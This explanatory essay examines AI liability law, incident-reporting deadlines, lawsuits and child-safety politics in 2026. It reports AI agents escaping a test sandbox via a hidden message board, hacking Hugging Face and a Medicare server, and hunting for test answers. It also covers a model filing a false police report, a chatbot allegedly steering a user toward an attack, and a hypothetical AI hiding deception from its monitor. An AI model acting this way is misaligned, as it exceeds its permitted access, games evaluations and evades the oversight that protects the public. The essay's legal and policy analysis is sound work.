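Suppose one developer, which operates in all three states, learns of two incidents at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. In the first, a teenager told its chatbot how he planned to harm himself, but a software fault stopped the chatbot from alerting parents, and he is now in hospital after harming himself. In the second, an agent in an internal test broke into a hospital's scheduling system while looking for figures on waiting times. The system failed, and a patient whose treatment was delayed suffered an injury.

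| | Failed alert | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | Consumer-safety reviewers, or the family | Staff who monitor agents, or the hospital |
| Who investigates | Product engineers and clinicians | Security engineers and the researchers who ran the test |
| Who probably decides whether to tell outsiders | Head of consumer safety, with lawyers | Heads of security and research, with lawyers |
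| Deadline for the police or a safety agency | None under these laws | 2 March, if people are still in danger |
| Deadline for New York and Illinois | None under these laws | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Deadline for California | None under these laws | 16 March |

The failed alert has no reporting deadline under SB 53 because it doesn't resemble a loss of control or any other reportable incident. The company might still have to tell the family, a court or a regulator under other rules. The break-in probably counts as a loss of control that caused an injury, though SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control".

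In both cases, someone has to establish what happened, preserve the records and decide quickly whom to tell. But different people learn of each case, and only the lawyers are likely to work on both. If the company has a single incident desk, its experience with failed alerts should help it report the second case faster. If research and consumer safety keep separate procedures, the security engineers may be writing their first report to a government.

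If the hospital had noticed nothing and no patient had been harmed, probably none of the deadlines in the right-hand column would apply. The incident would be a near miss, a smaller event that reveals the danger of a much larger one, and the company would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived its developer or another law applied.

### OpenAI's breach of a Medicare website

A similar case occurred in Australia on 19 June 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.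 The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When it couldn't find the figure in published statistics, it looked for another way to get it.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that it could run instructions on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

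OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach when it happened. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company began to review earlier test and training runs, and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. The government added to the delay, but OpenAI wrote to no one for the first 83 of the roughly 92 days it took the news to reach that office.

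OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It explained that it had wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Yet the account it emailed after four weeks was wrong on at least one point. OpenAI wrote that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early report with corrections would have served the Australians better, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies amend a report after filing it.

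However, none of the three American laws would have required a report. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. California's SB 53 was in force, but the breach caused no known death, injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, and OpenAI has not described the model as deceiving the company's own monitors. SB 53 also directs reports to California's emergency office, not to a foreign victim. If the breach had qualified, California's deadline would have been 27 August, and under a 72-hour rule it would have been 15 August. Both dates assume that the deadline is counted from when the company notices the breach, which took 54 days here, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly would get a later deadline.

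The breach suggests that consumer-protection work does not automatically prepare a company for such events. By September 2026, OpenAI had spent a year defending suits over harm to users, and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting it had promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Although that experience should have taught it to alert someone it knew early, it warned the authorities in Australia late and through a public inbox.

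Still, this is one incident, and the comparison with Tumbler Ridge is imperfect. Reporting a dangerous user harms a company less than admitting that its own model broke the rules, so OpenAI may have known what to do but had stronger reasons to wait. OpenAI has not published which teams handled the breach or whether anyone from consumer safety advised them. Without the experience of the suits, OpenAI might have taken even longer to write, or never written at all.

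OpenAI did learn from an incident of the same kind. It found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to look, and it says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered for the breach at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and described new measures to prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026). Kwon also oversees the investigators who handled the Tumbler Ridge account, so at least one senior person has experience of both kinds of failure and could make the teams share what they know.

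### Learning or going through the motions

Management research gives a reason to expect consumer-protection work to help firms prepare for catastrophic-risk laws. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's ability to recognise, take in and use new knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects. They were explaining why companies do their own research even when they could copy others, because without it they wouldn't understand what they were copying. By the same reasoning, a company that has learned to classify incidents and report them to one regulator should need less time to learn a second regulator's rules.

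Their theory also explains why transfer might fail. The old knowledge has to be related to the new, and departments have to share it. If the reviewers who know when to call the police about a user never talk to the security team, the company as a whole may not benefit.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, was more sceptical about what companies learn. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without spelling out how to comply. Many created equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which showed respect for the law but left managers free to go on much as before. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that federal judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. A company that practised this kind of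 symbolic compliance in consumer suits could do the same with catastrophic risk.

The new AI laws let a developer choose its own thresholds and write its own framework, which it then has to follow. This leaves room for vague frameworks, which are harder to violate than precise ones. But a court need not accept an industry's usual practice as sufficient care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat without a working radio fell below the required standard of care. Most tugs lacked one too, but a radio cost very little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

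The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, and no court has ruled on it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details. If that is right, OpenAI keeps a log of such incidents, as a well-prepared company would, but the state has learned little from it.

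Evidence from other industries gives some support to both theories. BP's refineries had an elaborate system for preventing minor injuries that did not extend to explosions. In nuclear power, Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that serious safety problems persisted in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance, partly through "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. They also describe a more encouraging study by Decker and Rauhut, which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk overall, not just on whether they meet the minimum rules. Under that scrutiny, firms have less to gain from a purely symbolic programme.

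The effect of a compliance programme may depend on whether someone in particular has to answer for the result. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used three decades of data on 708 private workplaces to compare measures meant to increase the number of women and Black people in management. Appointing staff or a committee responsible for the outcome did considerably more than diversity training, which had little effect. The study did not follow a compliance department as it took on a quite different risk, which would directly test whether experience with one risk helps with another. Averted disasters are also much harder to count than hiring decisions.

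Illinois may provide a better test from 2028, when its audits begin. Auditors could check whether developers with long experience of consumer suits report incidents faster than developers with little, or only keep more records. The public will see only a "high-level summary" of each audit, but the state's emergency agency and attorney general can ask for the full report.

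## Can consumer-harm cases reach catastrophic risk themselves?

The argument for displacement depends on the assumption that lawsuits make companies pay for harm to users but don't address larger dangers. That was nearly true until the summer of 2026. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California and several nonprofits have sued over loss of control, and eight other states have added claims about agents to suits that mainly concern ChatGPT's users. California and the nonprofits want court orders more than money, because damages are poorly suited to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of the claims about agents.

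### An alleged plan for an attack

Among the families' suits, *Gavalas v. Google* is one of the closest to catastrophic risk. Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 for wrongful death and product liability after his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, died by suicide. According to Fortune (2026), he alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent Jonathan to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's main airport and eliminate any evidence and any witnesses. The father's lawyers say Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was a conscious superintelligence, that the two were in love, and that he had to lead a war to free it, according to the Miami Herald. They allege that he drove 90 minutes to the site, gave up when a supply truck he was expecting never arrived, and died a few days later.

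Google says it designs its chatbots not to encourage self-harm. It also says that Gemini referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline several times, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*.

The truck never came, so no strangers were hurt and none can sue. If a jury sides with the father, compensatory damages will cover one death. The danger to people near the airport would matter mainly as evidence of how badly the chatbot behaved.

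The remedy would also be mostly consumer-protection work. A chatbot that challenges delusions is less likely to send a deluded person to an airport, but it may still help a calm and determined attacker with a pathogen. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that such cases could lead to rules requiring companies to test for specific harms before they release a model. He admitted that these tests would be narrower than the safety testing some people want.

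### Agents and a pledge in the states' suits

The complaints that eight states filed on 14 October 2026 go further. Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa also brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count could survive even if the court rejected all of Iowa's allegations about chatbots and children.

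Florida's earlier suit, from June, alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research but gave its Superalignment team only 1% to 2%, on older and weaker chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The team no longer existed when the first family sued, so the suits did not cause the alleged shortfall.

The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. That could influence decisions about computing power more than a fine that OpenAI pays from its general funds, because Altman has a large say in how the company divides its resources.

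A state can sue a company without waiting for an injured resident to do so. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reported that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued under a law that lets her act for all the Iowans a company has hurt. But consumer-protection laws mostly concern what companies sell, and OpenAI was not selling the agents that attacked Hugging Face. MLex (2026) noted that some observers think these laws are a poor fit for internal tests of products that aren't on the market.

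### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, so it ran the model without the classifiers that normally block such behaviour. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet, only to an internal copy of a software tool. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a chronology from a complaint that draws heavily on reports by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR:

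| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents have turned the tool into a hidden message board and found a way through it to the internet |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the tool |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents soon build a new message board |
| 10–11 July | Agents use leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems |

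The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several groups of its servers. About 700 took part. Some wrote in their reasoning that the conduct was "out of scope and unethical", but they did not try to alert a human. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it believed they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR's investigation concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Either way, the break-in was a near miss, because agents with the same abilities and a different task could have broken into a hospital or a power company.

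Fifteen states complained to OpenAI on 4 August that it had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was actually isolated, in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). They also demanded that the company stop all tests of the kind that led to the attack until it could show they were under control, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI announced that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The letter may have added to the pressure for a slowdown, but the break-in and OpenAI's own safety framework already gave the company strong reasons to slow down.

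### California's suit and the nonprofits' suits

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in, in a case that has little to do with distressed users. The state's Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed protections from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped.

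California relies on two legal theories. One is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state says that unsafe tests endanger anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, so it doesn't need to show that OpenAI sold anyone a defective product. The other is unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. The state says that OpenAI's statements about closely monitoring its models and testing them in secure environments were deceptive. This theory partly avoids the mismatch with consumer law, because the public heard the statements even though nobody bought the agents.

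OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and called the company's response "extensive and transparent" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California disputes that the response was transparent, saying that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, and that it answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages.

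The penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the unfair competition law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about five minutes. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those could be worth far more, but California would have to show which profits came from careless testing. The most important part of the suit is therefore probably the request for court orders that would change OpenAI's practices.

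Seven weeks earlier, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI over the same attack, alleging that the company broke California's computer crime law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quoted LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Since January 2026, California has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

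On 12 November four more nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several other incidents, including an Anthropic model that allegedly sent the Philadelphia police a false report. Few families have sued Anthropic, so suits over agents may put pressure on companies that consumer-harm litigation has barely affected.

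The four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing, and to ban AI from autonomously conducting research to build more capable AI. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks their evidence of control problems is substantial but that such an order will be much harder to justify. The judge would be halting an entire field of research under a general law on business practices, and would have to decide how to compare the capabilities of different models. No defendant had responded in court by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

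### Why damages are a poor fit

A private plaintiff normally needs an injury. If a company trains a model that could help make a pathogen and nobody uses it that way, nobody has a claim for damages, however reckless the company was. Even after a near miss, the victim may prefer not to sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. LASST therefore had to show an injury of its own. Its case is about losing control of 700 agents, but the injury it claims is that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. A judge may or may not accept that.

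Causation is also hard to prove. After a biological attack, victims would have to show that the model gave the attacker important help that a textbook or another model would not have given. The developer would reply that the attacker, who chose to kill, was responsible. Responsibility may also be divided between the company that made the model, the one that hosted it, the one that built an agent on it, and the user. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. It isn't obvious which company, if any, should compensate that customer.

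Tort liability does not cover every decision that contributes to harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and their progress pushes OpenAI to rush the release of a system that hurts people. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but too remotely for any court to hold it liable.

A plaintiff who can prove causation must usually also prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Proving negligence is harder while the industry is still working out what reasonable precautions are. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.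 A judge might similarly infer that a company was careless if its agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

None of this would help after a true catastrophe, because the company responsible couldn't pay the damages and, Weil adds, the legal system might no longer be working.

### What court orders and settlements can add

An injunction can apply before a catastrophe happens, and it works even if the company could never pay for the damage. An order to test agents safely would act like a regulator's minimum standard. It would protect some work on catastrophic risk even while consumer lawsuits gave companies more reason to build parental controls.

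An order's effect depends heavily on its wording. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. But OpenAI says it did not know about the attack on Hugging Face for days, so it could argue that a similar attack would not break the order. A company that watched its agents less closely could make that argument more easily. An order that required specific monitoring would avoid this problem, though a judge would need expert help to write it and keep it up to date.

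In September 2026, Florida sought a remedy closer to regulation, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If a court granted it, a suit that began with harm to users would change how OpenAI develops its models.

Companies can also agree to such terms. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The attorney general was deciding whether to allow the restructuring, so he could demand commitments without suing. OpenAI must also publish annual reports on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition, doubts that the company's overseers have enough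 staff and access to oversee it.

The agreement did not prevent the break-in. A committee that reviews each model before release may not catch a danger that arises during testing. Meta's settlement with the states seems to offer a stronger approach, because an independent auditor will monitor whether Meta complies. An AI company could agree to let an outside auditor inspect its tests of agents. Private settlements are less promising because the parties often keep the terms secret, as Character.AI and the families did.

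### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for catastrophic risk, in addition to compensation, before a catastrophe occurs. They would do so when an AI system causes a harm that the company can afford to pay for, but the way the system failed suggests that the result could easily have been catastrophic.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from another AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug then makes 100 participants seriously ill.

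| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensatory damages: 100 people × $100,000 | $10 million |
| Chance that using the system would cause an uninsurable catastrophe | 0.2% |
| Average harm from such a catastrophe | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm: 0.2% × $1 trillion | $2 billion |
| Punitive damages for each participant: $2 billion ÷ 100 | $20 million |

Punitive damages raise what the company pays from $10 million, which includes nothing for having risked a catastrophe, to $2.01 billion. Companies that expect such damages have a reason to look for deception in their systems before using them.

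American law would not currently allow such an award in most cases. Courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil concedes that plaintiffs could rarely prove either. The punitive damages here are also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. A multiple of nine would limit the punitive damages to $90 million, or 4.5% of the expected harm. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the recklessness requirement, but a state legislature can't remove the constitutional limit on the multiple.

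A jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%, and choosing 0.02% or 2% instead would change the award tenfold. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if nobody states it. A jury would at least know how the system had failed, whereas a regulator has to set rules before any failure.

The calculation also assumes that the danger always leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one such system in ten led to a successful суit, each award would have to be $20 billion to deter companies as much. If only one in a thousand did, each award would have to be $2 trillion, more than nearly any company could pay, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if such warnings are rare. The proposal also wouldn't address the attack on Hugging Face unless someone with a claim for damages sued.

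### The risk that companies hide the warning signs

A company that has to pay for near misses can avoid paying by reducing the underlying danger or by preventing the small failures that reveal it. Suppose the company in the clinical trial could spend $50 million on a narrow fix that stops its system from deceiving volunteers, or $500 million to correct the tendency to deceive, and that the lawsuit is certain if it does neither. The table leaves out the $10 million in compensation.

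| | Does nothing | Makes the narrow fix | Corrects the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | $0 | $50 million | $500 million |
| Punitive damages | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Total cost to the company | $2 billion | $50 million | $500 million |
| Expected harm from a catastrophe | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0 |

The company makes the narrow fix, which leaves the public in as much danger as before but without the warning. This is also a form of displacement, since the company puts its effort into the failures that courts can see.

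Weil grants that the cheapest ways to prevent smaller harms may not reduce the larger risk by a similar amount, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. OpenAI's response in early July shows how it could happen. The company took the compromised tool offline, which removed the agents' message board, and resumed testing two days later, but the agents built another board. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August was a more general remedy because it looks for many kinds of unauthorised action.

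In a longer 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil answers that punitive damages should rise with how much a company's steps to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the chance of catastrophe. In the example, the company would prevent the smaller harm with the narrow fix, which has no effect on the larger risk, so the punitive damages would be close to zero. The company would no longer gain by hiding the warning, but it would have no new reason to spend $500 million addressing the cause.

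Weil's answer therefore works only if there are other near misses that companies can't easily prevent. An agent that finds many different ways to deceive its monitors may be one, because a company would struggle to block each of them separately. Most consumer-harm cases are probably at the other extreme. Responding better to suicidal users saves lives but does little to keep agents under control, so under this approach courts should add little or nothing to a winning family's damages for catastrophic risk. *Gavalas* is in between, since a chatbot that reinforces fewer delusions would also endanger fewer strangers.

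### Industry custom, and the case for confining tort law

Courts often compare a company with its competitors when deciding whether it was careless. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argued that developers who don't adopt the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability. If most leading developers test whether their models can help make biological weapons, a developer that skips the test will find it harder to defend itself in court after an attack. Voluntary work on catastrophic risk by some companies can therefore put legal pressure on others to do the same.

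Industry custom can also protect companies that are all careless in the same way. Now that the leading developers have retreated from their promises to pause development, a plaintiff can't cite such promises as normal practice. A court may still decide that a whole industry falls short, as one did in the 1932 case about tugboats without radios. But radios were cheap and already available. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people, and a court can't easily fault a company for not using a method that doesn't exist.

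Weil prefers strict liability for this reason. Under negligence, a company that follows established practice is fairly safe from suits, so it gains little by inventing better methods. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm even if it followed established practice, so better methods save it money. Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for tort law, mainly to fill gaps until governments regulate AI. According to Weil, they worry that strict liability might hinder innovation and that courts might adapt too slowly. Weil agrees that judges may be too slow and wants legislatures to write the liability rules in advance.

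Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would limit tort law much more. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), he proposed that the government license and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that meet their safety standards. Developers could opt in, and those that did would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball doubts that judges and juries, deciding one case at a time, can produce sensible rules for a technology that changes so quickly.

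Certification could directly reward work on catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. But it would also shield certified developers from liability in some of the cases where tort law is most useful, when a customer misuses a model and causes harm that the developer can afford to pay for. Victims would depend on certifiers to set strict standards, and certifiers competing for developers' business may be tempted to set lenient ones. The protection also might not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer was misusing OpenAI's agents.

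## Does concern about children displace catastrophic risk in politics?

Companies prepare for the laws they expect, so lawsuits could displace catastrophic-risk work through politics as well as the courts. If a teenager's death leads legislators to require parental controls instead of tests for dangerous capabilities, companies will have less reason to run the tests. There is little sign of this so far. California passed laws on both children's safety and catastrophic risk in 2025 and again in 2026, and some of the same senators sponsor both kinds of bill in Congress. But in June 2026 the White House discussed a deal that could have traded away state laws on catastrophic risk in return for federal laws on children's safety.

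### Four views of the politics

Anton Leicht argues in *AI & Child Safety* that narrow laws for children use up political momentum. Legislators tend to act when a harm that upsets the public makes an abstract debate concrete, and he thinks the Raine suit created such a moment for AI. He fears legislators will use that moment for age limits and special versions of chatbots for children. He argues that developers like these measures because they expect them to end the pressure for regulation.

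Leicht also doubts that narrow measures work. Children lie about their age, change accounts or move to less careful services. When Britain introduced its Online Safety Act, downloads of VPNs soared. But the measures help companies shift blame. After another death, a developer could say that its system worked and the child, the parents or the school was at fault.

Leicht sees the larger problem as deciding in what ways persuasive AI systems should be allowed to influence people of any age. He thinks the current political momentum could also help lay the foundations for federal laws on the most advanced AI. But he favours having licensed private bodies enforce safety goals, an approach aimed mainly at near-term harms. So even if he is right about the momentum, legislators might not otherwise have used it to address weapons or loss of control.

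Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways" (*Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*). Such laws could pull companies in different directions and leave gaps in coverage. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and audits that treat harm to children as one risk among several.

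Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, told Transformer that concern for children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", where earlier discussion had been about winning a race with China. He wants companies to test AI products before children use them, as manufacturers test car seats. His organisation lobbied for AB 1064, a California bill whose original version would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit. Weiss thinks a broad search for what a product does wrong would help more than just children. But he also calls age checks the "linchpin" of most rules for children, and age checks do little about larger risks.

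Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers regulating how companies build a product to regulating harms, because the first approach can cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. This approach, known as safety by design, would also protect adults, who she says are just as vulnerable to manipulation. Leicht's objection applies less to such a law than to an age limit, since the law would address how chatbots influence everyone.

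### Do warnings about one AI risk reduce concern about another?

The best-known experiments on this question test the reverse of Leicht's fear. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

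The table gives the average difference between people who read about existential risk and the control group.

| Question | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause existential harms? | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Could AI cause immediate harms? | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| How likely are immediate harms? | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious would immediate harms be? | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

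An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. Warnings of catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and in February slightly more worried about immediate harms too. The only sign that the warnings distracted people from immediate harms was the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

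These results count against a simple trade-off between worries, but they don't show what happens when people read about children and chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate risks. That group's views on catastrophe would be more relevant here, but their paper concentrates on the effect in the other direction, and none of the present harms they name is a child's suicide. Reading a few headlines is also a poor substitute for a year of news coverage. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments don't establish how institutions set their agendas or where money, expertise and regulators' attention go.

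*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, gives some support to Weiss's view. It argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with more immediate harms, including harm to mental health. The study suggests how campaigners could win an audience for AI safety. It doesn't show that this audience would support rules on biological weapons, since someone who worries about AI because of a child's chatbot may want only an age limit.

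### Worry and attention

Psychologists have long debated whether people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces an old one. Studies after the 2008 recession found that economic trouble had reduced concern about climate change. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a larger test.

*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Tweets mentioning "covid" made up about 1.5% of the total, too few for the added volume alone to explain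 the fall. People seem to have remained almost as worried about climate change even though they talked about it much less.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that attention may be limited even if worry isn't. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer tweets about climate change when there were more Covid cases and deaths. It interpreted this as evidence that worry is limited, but the number of tweets is a better measure of attention than of worry.

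Legislatures depend on both voters' concern and time for hearings. Voters may be able to worry about suicidal teenagers and rogue agents at once, but a committee has only so many days for hearings. If concern about children does displace catastrophic risk in politics, the cause is more likely to be limited hearing time than voters who have stopped caring about catastrophic risk.

### California passed both

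California's record is the most useful evidence here because the state has passed several laws to protect children and several on catastrophic risk. Bills show what legislators paid attention to, but they provide little evidence of how companies later divided their staff.

On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk written by state senator Scott Wiener, according to StateScoop's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI bill*. Two weeks later he signed a group of bills on children's online safety, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said would create new safeguards on chatbots. Another senator, Steve Padilla, led the chatbot bill, the Washington Examiner reported. Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, which had lost much of its original content by then, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. The audit that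 Weiss hoped would catch wider dangers therefore failed, although SB 53, which addressed those dangers directly, became law.

Newsom signed both kinds of bill again in September 2026, this time on consecutive days. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), he first signed SB 813, on certifying independent evaluators of AI, and AB 1405, on registering AI auditors. The next day he signed 13 bills on children's online safety, including SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

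The coalitions were closer in 2026 than a year earlier. At least one legislator with strong ties to the children's campaign also worked on AI auditing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, the auditing bill, according to Ramos, and CalMatters lists her as an author of Adam's Law. Common Sense Media had also sponsored her 2025 law on warning labels for social media (Common Sense Media, *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections*, 2025).

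Adam's Law gives Leicht some support. It requires crisis plans, parental controls, time limits for minors and alerts to parents. OpenAI backed the law and had already built much of what it requires. But the law also requires outside audits of child safety, and companies could be liable if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm. That makes it harder for them to shift the blame to parents. The narrower chatbot law of 2025 did not end the pressure either, since legislators introduced 13 more bills within a year.

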